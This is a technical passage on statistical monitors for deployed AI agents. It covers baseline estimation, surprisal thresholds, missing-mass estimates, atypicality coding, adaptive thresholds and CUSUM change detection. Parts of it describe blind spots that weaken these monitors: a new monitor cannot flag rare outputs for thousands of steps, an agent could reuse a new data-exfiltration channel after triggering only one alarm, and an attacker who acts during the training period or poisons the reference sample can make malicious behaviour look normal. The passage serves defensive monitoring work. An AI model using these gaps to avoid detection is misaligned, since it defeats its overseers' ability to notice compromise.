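Tuning the constant has very little effect for monitors with more classes. The constant rises above 1 only when ln(1/δ) is greater than k, which for ten classes means a failure probability below about 1 in 22,000. With 100 classes, no realistic δ is small enough, so the rule is the same as Laplace's. I.i.d. outputs are also an idealisation, and when δ is one in a million, a failure of that assumption is probably a bigger risk than an unlucky sample.

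The remaining factor of ln k is unavoidable. If all n outputs in a stream belong to class 1, the baseline might contain only class 1, or it might put probability ln(1/δ)/n on a single other class, which would go unseen with probability about δ. The monitor can reserve probability ln(1/δ)/n for another class, but the stream doesn't show which one, so the monitor has to split this amount among k − 1 candidates. If one of them is real, its share is too small by a factor of k − 1, which adds about (ln(1/δ)/n) · ln(k − 1) to the error.

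Van der Hoeven and colleagues, who worked independently and at about the same time, turn this argument into a bound with a usable constant. Whatever the estimator, once n > (4/3) ln(1/δ) no guarantee at confidence 1 − δ can be smaller than

2 ln(k − 1) ln(1/δ) / (3n)

for all baselines. With 1,000 outputs and δ = 1% this is 0.0067 nats for ten classes and 0.021 for a thousand. They had to invent a proof technique for it. The standard one asks how hard it is to tell two candidate baselines apart, and so misses the factor of ln k, which arises because all k − 1 candidates look alike at once. They replaced the question with an easier task, naming one candidate that is *not* the true baseline, and showed that even this fails too often.

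Their own estimator comes within a factor of ln ln k of the optimum. It averages the monitor's running predictions over the second half of the stream and adds a constant only to classes that were rare in the first half. They also show that raw frequencies achieve the ideal rate if every class has a probability of at least 32 ln(k/δ)/n, which for ten classes and δ = 1% means at least 221 expected occurrences each. The coding agent would need about 44,000 outputs to reach that for web fetches. An operator can't check this condition because it depends on the true probabilities.

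The next table shows how many outputs each result requires to guarantee an error below 0.058 nats with ten classes. It lists total failure probabilities, so δ in Mourtada's bound is a quarter of the figure shown.

| Result | Order of the error | Outputs needed, 1% failure | Outputs needed, one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal (large-n limit, not a guarantee) | (k + ln(1/δ))/n | 330 | 650 |
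| Markov's inequality, Laplace | k/(nδ) | 17,000 | 170 million |
| Canonne and colleagues, Laplace | (k + √k ln^(5/2)(k/δ))/n | 70,000 | 425,000 |
| Mourtada, Laplace | (k + ln(1/δ) ln ln(1/δ))/n | 39 million | 97 million |
| Van der Hoeven and colleagues, own estimator | (k ln ln k + ln k ln(1/δ))/n | 220,000 | 500,000 |

Mourtada's bound has the best order of the three for Laplace, but its constant of 110,000 makes the resulting number nearly useless. At 1%, the crude Markov bound is the tightest. The constants come from the proofs, and the true requirement is probably much closer to the first row. The theorems are a good guide to how the error scales with k, n and δ, but an operator who needs an actual figure would do better to simulate streams from a few plausible baselines and look at the worst 1%.

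### The chance that the next output is new

The missing mass is the total true probability of the classes not yet seen, which is the probability that the next output belongs to a new class. A monitor that raised an alarm at every new class would raise alarms at this rate even if nothing had changed.

A class with probability pᵢ has a (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ chance of being unseen after n outputs, so the expected missing mass is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all classes. Each term is largest when pᵢ is about 1/n, because much more common classes have almost certainly appeared already and much rarer ones have little probability to contribute. After 1,000 outputs, the worst case is the class from the start of this section, which has a probability of 0.001. It has a 37% chance of being absent, so it contributes 0.00037 to the expected missing mass.

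The monitor can estimate the missing mass without the pᵢ. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by n. Suppose the monitor sorts shell commands by the program they run, and the first 1,000 commands run 60 different programs, 12 of them exactly once. The estimated chance that the next command runs a new program is 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

I. J. Good published the Good–Turing method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It came out of their codebreaking work at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025). Turing had a simple argument for the method, but Good later forgot the details, and *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) describes the argument as lost.

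A modern justification leaves out one output at a time. A command would have been new to a monitor that had seen only the other 999 exactly when its program occurs once in the whole sample, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 commands. For i.i.d. outputs, the average of this fraction is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 outputs. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to recover the known result that the mean squared error is of order 1/n for every baseline.

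An operator may care about only some of the unseen classes, such as programs that use the network. If 3 of the 12 programs seen once are network programs, the same reasoning gives an estimate of 0.3% for the total probability of unseen network programs. Feldman and colleagues show that this restricted estimate is equally accurate if the operator chose the category before seeing the sample. If the choice depends on the sample, the estimate can be very inaccurate. For example, the category "every program except those seen exactly once" contains all the unseen programs, but the estimate for it is always zero. Feldman and colleagues also prove that the estimate remains accurate if the operator chooses from a sufficiently simple family of categories, or if the choice reveals little about the sample.

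The Good-Turing estimate also counts invalid outputs. *NOVA* (2026), which applies it to samples from an AI generator, notes that it therefore gives only an upper estimate of the unseen valid outputs. In the shell example, every misspelled command would look like a program seen once and raise the estimate.

An error of order 1/√n is large compared with 1.2%. Mourtada quotes an older bound by McAllester and Ortiz, under which the missing mass exceeds its mean by less than √(ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 outputs and δ = 1%, this margin is 6.8 percentage points, which makes it hard to promise an operator that new programs will be rare.

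Mourtada's own bound replaces the square root with a term of order ln(1/δ)/n. With probability at least 1 − 8δ, the missing mass is at most

(336 s° + 2500e · ln(1/δ)) / n.

Here s° is roughly the number of classes whose probability is close to 1/n, and Mourtada evaluates it at a sample size of n/112. The same bound covers the total probability of all classes that occurred at most a quarter as often as expected. Bounding this total is more useful for a monitor than bounding the missing mass alone, because a class seen once when it was expected eight times is nearly as misleading as one that never appeared.

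To guarantee a missing mass of order ε, the operator therefore needs a number of outputs proportional to ln(1/δ)/ε instead of ln(1/δ)/ε². For ε = 0.1% and δ = 1%, that is about 4,600 outputs instead of 4.6 million, before constants. In most cases the dependence on δ can't improve further. If a group of classes has a total probability of 0.0046, there is a 1% chance that none of them appears in 1,000 outputs, and no analysis of the sample can rule that out. The constants are again very large, and Mourtada's bound improves on the older one only when n reaches the hundreds of millions.

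### More classes than outputs

Laplace smoothing becomes inaccurate when the list of classes is very long, as in the earlier example of an agent that uses only ten of its 1,000 tools. If the agent instead has k = 5,000 tools and uses ten of them with the probabilities in the original table, the Laplace estimator's expected error after 1,000 outputs is 1.79 nats, by the exact identity from the last section. That is about 30 times the change the monitor is supposed to detect.

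For Mourtada's remedy, which adds D/k to each count, where D is the number of distinct classes seen so far, he bounds the expected error by

(2.4 s + 2 s° ln(ek/s°)) / (n + 1),

where s is roughly the number of classes common enough to show up in n outputs, and s° is now evaluated at n/2. More precisely, s is the sum of npᵢ over all classes, with each term capped at 1. In the example s = 10 and s° is about 0.22, so the bound is 0.029 nats, some 60 times smaller than Laplace's error.

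The length of the list enters only through the logarithm, and only in combination with s°. Once all ten tools have appeared, the monitor has identified the ones in use, so the other 4,990 hardly matter. Before that, it has the same guessing problem that produced the factor of ln k above. Mourtada shows that some such penalty is unavoidable. For s no larger than either n or k/55, there is always a baseline with at most s classes in use for which the error is at least s ln(ek/s)/(300n), with probability approaching 1 as s grows. For high confidence, he adjusts the constant to max{D, ln(1/δ)}/k and proves a bound whose confidence term is again ln k · ln(1/δ)/n.

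Good-Turing can also estimate the probabilities of individual classes. Before normalisation, a class seen N times in n samples gets (N + 1)/n, multiplied by the number of classes seen N + 1 times and divided by the number seen N times. If 12 programs occurred once and 5 occurred twice, each program seen once counts as 2 · 5/12 = 0.83 of an occurrence, and the unseen programs share the remaining probability. But if no program occurred exactly eight times, every program seen seven times gets probability zero, so users smooth the counts by hand and switch to raw frequencies for common classes.

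Han and colleagues remove most of these choices by estimating from the data how class probabilities are distributed, then using that estimate to correct each count. They compare estimators with an ideal one that knows the list of true probabilities but not which class has which. When classes are numerous, their method's excess error over this ideal shrinks like n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, while the usual modified Good-Turing estimator's can't shrink faster than about n^(−1/2). Their method also did consistently better on simulated data, English text and U.S. Census data. A monitor that tracks thousands of programs or web domains is close to the setting the method was designed for, but with ten classes it would have little to learn from.

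A monitor can also fill in missing classes by borrowing from a similar deployment. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) mixes the estimate from the new sample with a known distribution within a KL divergence Δ of the truth. With suitable weights, the worst-case expected error is about the smaller of (k − 1)/(2n) and Δ. After 50 outputs from a new ten-class agent, (k − 1)/(2n) is 0.09 nats. If another team's agent has a baseline within 0.02 nats, the mixture is guaranteed an expected error of at most 0.02 nats. In the paper's experiments on Wikipedia text, sharing word counts between words of similar meaning consistently improved predictions of the next word. However, someone running a monitor has to know or guess Δ before the new agent has produced enough outputs to measure it. Δ is also infinite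 if the new agent uses even one tool to which the old baseline gives probability zero.

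## Flagging single outputs as anomalous

### From surprisal to a false-alarm rate

The simplest detector flags any output whose surprisal exceeds a fixed threshold. A threshold of ln 100 = 4.61 nats flags every output that the monitor had given a probability below 1/100. If the monitor's estimates match the coding agent's true baseline, this threshold flags web fetches (5.30 nats) but not network commands (4.20 nats). *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a much broader risk monitor for deployed AI, but it also starts each cycle by comparing predicted and observed behaviour.

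A fixed threshold doesn't account for how probable the other outputs are. If an agent used 1,000 tools equally often, every output would have a surprisal of ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, and the monitor would flag all of them although none is unusual. The calibrated rule of Hyndman and Frazier replaces the surprisal with the probability of a surprisal at least as large. In this example, that probability is 1 for every output, so the monitor flags nothing.

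When outputs come from the baseline, the calibrated rule has a false-alarm rate of at most α. With ten classes, the rate can take only a few values. It is 0.5% if the rule flags only web fetches and 2% if it also flags network commands. The next possible rate is 14%, because the next two classes have the same probability and the rule has to flag both. An operator who sets α to 5% therefore gets a false-alarm rate of 2%.

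Even a correct false-positive rate can produce many false alarms. Hyndman and Frazier tested 29,240 French mortality figures at α = 1%, which should give about 292 false positives. They kept an anomaly only if at least three age groups of the same sex were anomalous in the same year, and the 309 that remained coincided with wars and epidemics. A company that runs many copies of an agent could similarly ignore alarms unless several copies trigger them at about the same time, but it would then miss a single compromised copy.

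The calibrated rule also depends on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Hyndman and Frazier therefore use the model only to compute surprisals, and estimate an observation's tail probability as the share of observations with a surprisal at least as large as its own. The model then only has to rank the unusual observations correctly. In one simulation, they drew data from a normal distribution but computed surprisals from a distribution with much heavier tails. The wrong model's tail probabilities were far too large, but the observed shares were close to the true values. This method makes little difference for a monitor that counts classes, because its probabilities are already smoothed shares. It matters more if the probabilities come from a more complex source, such as a second language model.

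The observed share is accurate only if enough observations lie beyond the threshold. Hyndman and Frazier suggest that nα should be at least 10, which gives a relative error of about 30%. That requires 1,000 outputs when α is 1% and 100,000 when α is 1 in 10,000. For smaller samples they fit a smooth curve (a generalised Pareto distribution) to the largest 10% of surprisals and extrapolate. This wouldn't suit the ten-class monitor, since its surprisals take at most ten values and have no smooth tail.

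Surprisal also works for numerical outputs such as response length, where it can catch values that fall between two common ranges. Hyndman and Frazier simulated 990 observations around two separate centres and placed ten more in the gap between them. Their surprisal methods detected between 87% and 96% of the ten on average. The local outlier factor, a standard method that compares the density around each point with the density around its neighbours, detected 51%. A method that measures distance from the median detected none, because the median lies in the gap.

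An output may be unusual only in its context. Hyndman and Frazier looked for Test cricketers who had finished unusually many innings without being dismissed. The most anomalous was Shaun Pollock, with 39 such innings out of 156. That proportion isn't exceptional by itself, but their model predicted only 14.1 for a player with his scoring rate and year of debut. A monitor could likewise keep separate probabilities for each type of task, so that a web fetch would be normal when the user asks about a library's documentation and odd when the user asks to rename a variable. The monitor would then have fewer outputs from which to learn each set of probabilities.

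### What a new monitor cannot flag

The Laplace estimator never gives a class a probability below 1/(n + k), which is its estimate for a class it hasn't seen. After n outputs, the largest surprisal that any output can have is therefore

−ln(1/(n + k)) = ln(n + k).

Suppose the operator wants alarms only for outputs with a probability below 1 in 10,000, and sets the threshold at ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats. With k = 10, no output can reach this threshold until n + 10 = 10,000, which takes 9,990 outputs. An agent that makes 200 tool calls an hour takes about 50 hours to produce that many. Until then, the monitor can't raise an alarm, even if the agent does something it has never done before.

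The next table gives the ceiling, in nats, for ten classes. The last column assumes the monitor starts with counts from 10,000 earlier outputs.

| Live outputs seen, n | Laplace, ln(n + 10) | KT, ln(2n + 10) | Laplace with 10,000 earlier outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 9.21 |
| 100 | 4.70 | 5.35 | 9.22 |
| 1,000 | 6.92 | 7.61 | 9.31 |
| 5,000 | 8.52 | 9.21 | 9.62 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 9.90 | 9.90 |

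Once the monitor has seen a class, the ceiling for that class drops. After one occurrence the estimate is 2/(n + k), so a second occurrence can't reach the threshold until 19,990 outputs. An agent that began sending data out through a new channel after 10,000 outputs would trigger one alarm and could then use the channel again without triggering another. The calibrated rule is slower if several classes are still unseen, because it adds their probabilities. With two unseen classes, it also needs 19,990 outputs before it can flag either at α = 1 in 10,000.

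Adding a smaller constant c to each count raises the ceiling to ln(n/c + k). The KT estimator, with c = 1/2, reaches the threshold after 4,995 outputs. Mourtada's rule for long lists of classes reaches it much sooner. For the earlier agent that uses only ten of its 1,000 tools, the rule gives each unused tool a probability of 1 in 10,000 after 90 outputs. But the 990 unused tools have a total probability of 9.9%, so a monitor that flagged the first use of any of them would, by its own estimate, have about a one in ten chance of raising an alarm at the next output. The calibrated rule avoids this because it gives each unused tool a tail probability of 9.9%.

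The ceiling reflects the limited sample as well as the choice of estimator. If a class is absent from 1,000 i.i.d. outputs, its true probability could easily be 0.001, and even a class with probability 0.003 has a 5% chance of being absent. To rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the monitor would need about 30,000 outputs without an occurrence. By that standard, the Laplace estimator allows the alarm too early.

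Lowering the threshold to ln 100 would let the monitor raise alarms after about 90 outputs, but it would then flag any output from a class it hadn't yet seen. The coding agent has a 64% chance of making no web fetch in its first 90 outputs, in which case its first web fetch triggers an alarm, however routine it is. The monitor needs information from outside its own stream to be both sensitive and selective from the start.

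### Priors and reference samples

The operator can use their own expectations to give each class i an imaginary count aᵢ. The estimate then becomes (Nᵢ + aᵢ)/(n + A), where A is the sum of these counts. Laplace's rule is the case in which every aᵢ is 1.

Suppose one of the ten classes contains changes to access permissions, and the operator expects them to make up 1 in 20,000 outputs. With A = 10, the imaginary count for this class is 0.0005. If the first output is a permission change, its surprisal is ln 20,000 = 9.90 nats, which triggers an alarm. The estimate then jumps to 1.0005/11, or 9%, so a second permission change looks ordinary. With A = 10,000, the second change would still have a surprisal of 8.8 nats. But this prior carries as much weight as the first 10,000 real outputs, so if the operator's expectations are wrong, the monitor will be slow to correct them.

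A reference sample is usually a better source. If the monitor starts with the counts from m outputs recorded in testing or in an earlier deployment, the Laplace ceiling becomes ln(m + n + k), and with m = 9,990 the monitor can flag an unseen class from the first live output. *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality* (Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton, 2017) estimates the baseline by applying the KT estimator to the training counts alone, so that unusual live data cannot change it.

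The reference sample has to resemble the deployment's normal outputs. Suppose a class is absent from the 9,990 reference outputs but makes up 1% of normal live outputs. With a threshold of ln 1,000, the monitor would flag about the first 11 occurrences before its estimate of the class's probability rose high enough to stop the flags.

The reference sample may also contain the behaviour the monitor is supposed to catch. If 20 of the 9,990 outputs are malicious uploads in a class of their own, that class starts with a surprisal of 6.2 nats, well below the threshold of 9.21. Hyndman and Frazier warn that anomalies can mask themselves in this way, and recommend robust estimation methods where possible. With class counts, the most practical precaution is probably for someone to read the rare outputs in the reference sample before using it.

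### Adapting the threshold to feedback

Even with a good baseline, the operator may not know where to set the threshold. In *Sequential anomaly detection in the presence of noise and limited feedback*, Maxim Raginsky, Rebecca Willett and colleagues describe FHTAGN (Filtering and Hedging for Time-varying Anomaly recoGNition), a method that adjusts the threshold after a user's corrections.

The filtering step predicts the next output. The model comes from an exponential family, a broad type of distribution that includes class probabilities as well as models of many features at once. After each output, the method moves the model a small step towards what it has just observed. For class probabilities, the update works out to

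new p̂ᵢ = (1 − η) · old p̂ᵢ + η · (1 if the output was in class i, and 0 otherwise),

where η is the step size. If η is 1/t at output t, this is a running average and gives the raw frequencies, except that the method keeps the model within limits set in advance, so no probability reaches zero. If η is 1/√t, recent outputs count for more. At the 10,000th output the step size is then 0.01, and a single web fetch raises an estimate of 0.005 to 0.015.

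The method can also correct for recording errors if their rate is known. Suppose software records whether each output uses the network, and is wrong 10% of the time. FHTAGN replaces a recorded 1 with 1.125 and a recorded 0 with −0.125, so that the average equals the true value. When the true value is 1, for example, the average is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1.

In its hedging step, FHTAGN flags an output as anomalous if its predicted probability, usually on a transformed scale, is below a threshold. With a logarithmic scale, this is the same as flagging an output whose surprisal is above a threshold. The surprisal threshold rises by a fixed amount when the user reports a false alarm, falls by the same amount when the user reports a missed anomaly, and stays the same after a correct decision or without feedback.

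Users can give feedback whenever they like, or the software can ask for it with probability 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the output's surprisal and the threshold. With d in nats, it always asks about an output at the threshold, half the time about one that is 1 nat away, and one time in ten about one that is 9 nats away. Raginsky and colleagues point out that raw probabilities are sometimes as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the distances between such numbers are so small that the software would ask about almost everything if it used them.

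### Guarantees without assumptions about the source

FHTAGN's guarantees require the recording errors to be random, but they hold for any sequence of outputs, including one chosen by an adversary trying to disable the detector.

The filtering step guarantees that, with step size 1/t, regret after T outputs is at most a constant times ln T + 1. With step size 1/√t, the predictor can also compete with a sequence of distributions that changes over time, and its regret grows like √T times (1 + the total amount of change in that sequence).

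The constant depends on the smallest probability the model can assign. With two classes and a minimum probability of 1 in 10,000, the first bound is about 20,000 · (ln T + 1) nats. The KT estimator's worst-case regret for two classes is only 5.2 nats after 10,000 outputs. The FHTAGN bound covers a much wider range of models, but it gives almost no useful guarantee for a monitor meant to detect rare classes.

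The guarantee for the hedging step is that the number of wrong decisions exceeds the total hinge loss of the best fixed threshold chosen in hindsight by at most √T times the width of the range in which the threshold can move. The hinge loss is zero for an output at least 1 unit on the correct side of the threshold, rises to 1 at the threshold, and keeps rising on the wrong side.

If the threshold can move within a range of 10 nats, the bound allows 1,000 extra mistakes in 10,000 outputs. When 1% of those outputs are anomalies, a monitor that never raised an alarm would make only 100 mistakes. The extra mistakes allowed don't fall below 1% of outputs until the stream exceeds a million outputs, so the guarantee has little practical value for rare anomalies on shorter streams. The bound holds on average for all outputs if the software asks for feedback at random, as described above, but it covers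 only the outputs that received feedback if users decide when to respond.

### FHTAGN in experiments

Raginsky and colleagues first tested the threshold on simulated data, with 1,000 observations of 500 yes/no features and a 10% error rate in each feature. The underlying probabilities changed three times, and the 25 observations after each change counted as anomalies, 75 in all. When FHTAGN chose when to ask for feedback, it made 30 mistakes (3 false alarms and 27 missed anomalies), while the best fixed threshold made 44. When feedback came after every alarm but after only 20% of missed anomalies, FHTAGN made 34 mistakes and the best fixed threshold made 46.

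They then used 902 days of email from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. For each day, the data recorded which of 75,511 addresses had sent or received a message. A day counted as truly anomalous if the words in its emails differed enough from those of the previous ten days. FHTAGN made 73 mistakes, compared with 143 for the best fixed threshold. Most of the improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 96 to 35. One of the most anomalous days it detected was 18 October 2001, two days after Enron reported a third-quarter loss of $618 million.

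The method used feedback on only 91 days, but each answer also required the text of the previous ten days, so the software had to process 523 days of text. An analyst who needs context to judge an output would face a similar increase in work. Both thresholds in these tests used the same predicted probabilities, so the results support adapting the threshold but provide little evidence about whether the filtering step is better than other predictors.

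Raginsky and colleagues concede one major drawback, the computation needed for the log partition function, which makes the model's probabilities sum to 1. This is trivial for ten classes. For a model of 30 yes/no features that influence one another in pairs, calculating it directly means summing about a billion combinations, and no efficient exact method exists for such models in general. Approximations exist, but they require solving an optimisation problem, which may take too long if the monitor has to do it for every output. In the Enron test, the model treated the addresses as independent, which made the calculation easy but ignored which people tend to write on the same days.

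### Outputs that are too regular

A surprisal threshold, fixed or adaptive, flags improbable outputs, so it can miss faults that make outputs too regular. Suppose a diagnostic classifier normally reports half of its scans as positive, in random order, until a fault makes it report every scan as negative. Each negative report has a surprisal of 1 bit (0.69 nats), the same as before the fault, so no threshold can separate the faulty reports from normal ones. Applying the threshold to whole sequences doesn't help either, because 17 negatives in a row have the same probability as any other sequence of 17 reports, 1 in 131,072.

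Høst-Madsen and colleagues use code length to catch such cases. They call a segment of data atypical if a code can describe it in fewer bits by itself than the best code for typical data can. The separate description has to be complete enough for someone to decode it. For a segment of l yes/no outputs it must contain:

- a marker that an atypical segment starts here, which costs τ bits, where the operator expects such a segment to start about once in 2^τ outputs;
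- the length of the segment, which costs roughly log₂ l bits;
- the proportion p̂ of positives, which costs about ½ log₂ l bits;
- the outputs themselves, given that proportion.

Subtracting this total from the length of the typical code gives the condition for an alarm,

l · D(p̂‖p) > τ + (3/2) log₂ l,

with the divergence in bits. For the broken classifier, p is 1/2 and p̂ is 0, so D(p̂‖p) is 1 bit. With τ = 10, a run of 16 negatives gives 16 on both sides, which is not quite enough. For a run of 17, the typical code needs 17 bits and the separate description only 16.1, so the segment is atypical.

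A fault that made the classifier alternate strictly between positive and negative would keep p̂ at one half and the divergence at zero. The segment's own code has to use the previous report as context to detect this fault. A KT estimator that keeps separate counts for reports that follow a positive and reports that follow a negative can encode 21 alternating reports in about 6 bits. The marker and the length bring the total to 20.4 bits, just under the 21 bits of the typical code. Høst-Madsen and colleagues use context tree weighting, an algorithm that averages over many contexts of different lengths.

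The rule needs both code lengths because a monitor that only checked how well outputs compress would miss a classifier whose rate of positives changed from one third to two thirds. Both streams compress equally well, but encoding the new stream with the old code takes an extra third of a bit per report, which is enough to make a segment of 57 reports atypical at τ = 10.

A single output can also count as atypical if it is rare enough. With ten classes, encoding one output without a model takes log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, and the marker adds 10 bits. The output is therefore atypical only if its baseline probability is below 1 in 10,240. A monitor that relied on the Laplace estimator would again have to wait for more than 10,000 outputs before it could estimate a probability that low.

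### False alarms and the frozen baseline

If typical data are fair coin tosses, the probability that a given segment of length l meets the condition by chance is at most 2^(1−τ)/l^(3/2). At τ = 10 and l = 17, that is about 1 in 36,000. Each output belongs to many segments, any of which could cause a false alarm, but Høst-Madsen and colleagues prove that the probability of an output belonging to at least one atypical segment is still small, of order √τ · 2^(−τ). They also show that the rule must count the bits needed to state the segment's length. Without them, (3/2) log₂ l would become ½ log₂ l, and every output would belong to some atypical segment with probability 1.

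They argue that alarms raised by chance are not really errors, since a casino would want to investigate a very long winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. But a monitor's operator has to spend time investigating every alarm, so the alarm rate still matters.

The code for typical data must not learn from the segment under test. Høst-Madsen and colleagues trained a coder on a source that mostly repeated the pattern 101, then gave it data that mostly repeated 100. When the coder kept learning, it learned the new pattern so quickly that the difference in code length almost disappeared. When they froze it after training, the difference was clear. This complicates matters for a monitor that learns its baseline from the live stream. A reasonable compromise would be to encode each segment with the counts from before it began, although a slow change could still affect those counts.

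Høst-Madsen and colleagues inserted other data into a record of 40,000 real coin tosses. The algorithm located a segment from RANDU, a once widely used random number generator with known defects, as well as segments derived from heartbeats and from the lengths of successive words in a book. It also found fragments of bacterial and viral DNA in human DNA, and a stretch of abnormal rhythm in a heart recording. These are individual demonstrations, without detection rates or comparisons with other methods. The search requires a lot of computation because it tests every starting point and every length, with a new context tree for each starting point. The software was too slow for atypical segments longer than a few hundred symbols, so the researchers cut out the middle of each DNA fragment they inserted.

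## Detecting a lasting change against a learned baseline

An agent that quadruples its network use still makes mostly ordinary tool calls, and even its network commands have a surprisal of only 4.2 nats under the baseline. A monitor therefore has to add up evidence over many outputs to detect such a change quickly with few false alarms.

### CUSUM with known distributions

The standard way to do this is Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The monitor keeps a running total W, which starts at zero. For each output x it computes

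W ← max(W, 0) + ln(q(x)/p(x)),

and it raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b. Outputs that are more common after the change push W up, and outputs that are less common push it down. The reset at zero stops a long normal period from building up a large negative total, which the evidence for a later change would first have to cancel.

For the coding agent, a network command or a web fetch adds 1.39 to W, a shell command subtracts 0.24, and the other seven classes don't change W. Before the change, the agent runs 14 shell commands for every network command or web fetch, so W keeps falling back to zero. With b = 13.8, an alarm requires at least ten network commands or web fetches.

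Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, give a short proof that the average run length is at least e^b. It is easiest to follow as a story about a gambler. Before each output, the gambler adds one unit of money to whatever is already on the table, and the output then multiplies the total by q(x)/p(x). If V is the money on the table, then

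V ← (1 + V) · q(x)/p(x).

While outputs come from p, the average multiplier is Σ pᵢ · qᵢ/pᵢ = Σ qᵢ = 1. The bets are fair, so the expected total after n outputs is the n units that the gambler has paid in. The expected total also equals the expected amount paid in if the gambler uses the outputs so far to decide when to stop. If the gambler stops as soon as the total V reaches e^b, the average amount paid in is at least e^b units, so the average wait is at least e^b outputs. CUSUM multiplies the larger of e^W and 1 where the gambler multiplies 1 + V, so e^W can never exceed V, and CUSUM can't raise an alarm before the gambler stops.

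To get an average run length of one million, the operator sets b = ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8. The true average run length is usually longer because e^W tends to be well below V.

After the change, each output adds D(q‖p) to W on average, so W takes about b/D(q‖p) outputs to climb from zero to b. With a divergence of 0.05 nats, that is 13.8/0.05, or about 276 outputs. For the coding agent, whose divergence is 0.058, it is about 240. The last step can overshoot the threshold by at most 1.39 nats, so the agent's mean delay is at most 263 outputs. Reducing false alarms from one in 10,000 outputs to one in a million adds only about 80 outputs to that delay. When p and q are both known, no other rule with the same limit on false alarms has a smaller worst-case delay, a result that Halme and colleagues trace to Moustakides (1986).

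### An estimated baseline

Now suppose the monitor still knows q but has only an estimate p̂ of the baseline. Each output adds ln(q(x)/p̂(x)) to W. If nothing has changed, the average of this quantity is

Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ) = D(p‖p̂) − D(p‖q).

The second term is the downward drift that W would have with the correct baseline, and the first is the estimation error, which works against it. W drifts downwards in normal operation only if

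D(p‖p̂) < D(p‖q).

If this condition fails, the monitor raises false alarms at a steady rate. For example, with an error of 0.06 nats and D(p‖q) = 0.04, W gains 0.02 nats per output and reaches the threshold of 13.8 after about 690 outputs instead of a million. Doubling the threshold would only double the number of outputs before a false alarm.

(The divergence in this condition runs in the opposite direction from the one that sets the delay. For the coding agent, D(p‖q) is 0.040 and D(q‖p) is 0.058.)

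The Laplace estimator's expected error is at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/(n + 1)). With ten classes and D(p‖q) = 0.05, this bound meets the condition after 175 outputs. Reducing the error to one-tenth the size of the change takes about 1,800 outputs. The table gives the corresponding figures for other sizes of change, assuming the divergence is the same in both directions.

| Divergence (nats) | Outputs until the Laplace bound is below it | Outputs until the bound is below a tenth of it | CUSUM delay, run length of one million |
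|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 445 | 69 |
| 0.05 | 175 | 1,795 | 276 |
| 0.01 | 895 | 8,995 | 1,382 |

Learning the baseline takes roughly (k − 1)/D outputs and detecting a change takes roughly b/D, so a change one-fifth the size requires about five times as many outputs for both.

These learning times are based on the average error over possible streams, so they don't guarantee the error on any one stream. After 175 outputs, the bound on the average error is only just below the size of the change, and an unlucky sample could easily give an error larger than the change.

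An estimated baseline can shorten the run length considerably even when W drifts downwards. Consider a chatbot that normally refuses 2% of requests, and a monitor designed to detect a rise to 8%. The first 1,000 outputs should contain about 20 refusals, but there is roughly a one in ten chance that they contain 14 or fewer. With 14 refusals, the Laplace estimate is 1.5%, and the error D(p‖p̂) is 0.0008 nats, less than a fortieth of D(p‖q), which is 0.034 nats.

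However, the gambler's bets are no longer fair, because refusals occur more often than the monitor's odds imply, and the average multiplier is 1.022 instead of 1. The proof still works if we raise every multiplier to a power θ, here 0.725, that brings the average back to 1. The guaranteed run length is then e^(θb) instead of e^b. With b = 13.8, it is about 22,000 outputs instead of a million. The operator could restore the million by raising b to 19, which would make the delay about 40% longer, but choosing the right b requires knowing the true refusal rate.

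### Training periods

The simplest remedy is to let the monitor learn for a while before it can raise alarms. For an agent that makes 200 tool calls an hour, a training period of 1,800 outputs takes nine hours.

During those hours the agent has no protection against a lasting change, and anything it does becomes part of the baseline. If an attacker takes control in the second hour, most of the training sample will come from the compromised agent. The monitor will then treat that behaviour as normal, and it may raise an alarm when someone removes the attacker.

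After training, the monitor can freeze the estimate or keep updating it. Freezing is better for detection. Suppose the monitor trains on 1,800 outputs, the coding agent then changes, and the monitor keeps counting. By the time 240 outputs have come from q, they make up 12% of the sample, and D(q‖p̂) has fallen from 0.058 to 0.039. W climbs more slowly just as it approaches the threshold. (A frozen baseline goes out of date if normal behaviour drifts.)

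An operator can shorten the training by merging classes. If the monitor records only whether each tool call uses the network, k falls from ten to two, and the bound on the expected error is about nine times smaller at any given time. The monitor loses little evidence about this change, since D(q‖p) falls only from 0.058 to 0.053. But with two classes it can't detect an agent that stops reading files before it edits them.

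### Predictions and codes in place of an unknown q

So far we have assumed that the output distribution after the change, q, is known. If it isn't, the monitor can replace q with a prediction q̂ learned from recent outputs. This doesn't weaken the run-length guarantee if the baseline is correct, because the gambler's average multiplier is Σ q̂ᵢ, which equals 1 for any prediction made before the output arrives.

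Using the estimate q̂ lengthens the delay, because after the change W gains only D(q‖p) − D(q‖q̂) per output on average. If the monitor applies the Laplace estimator to the last 100 outputs, all from after the change, the expected error D(q‖q̂) for the coding agent is about 0.040 nats. That leaves a gain of 0.018 per output, less than a third of D(q‖p), which is 0.058. A longer window would eventually predict better, but it would take longer to clear out the outputs from before the change.

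Halme and colleagues run windows of 2, 4, 8 and more outputs in parallel and give more weight to those that have recently predicted best. Short windows get the most weight just after a change, and longer ones get the most later. Halme and colleagues prove that the detection delay is still ln γ/D(q‖p) to leading order, where γ is the required run length, with a smaller remainder than the one known for a single fixed window.

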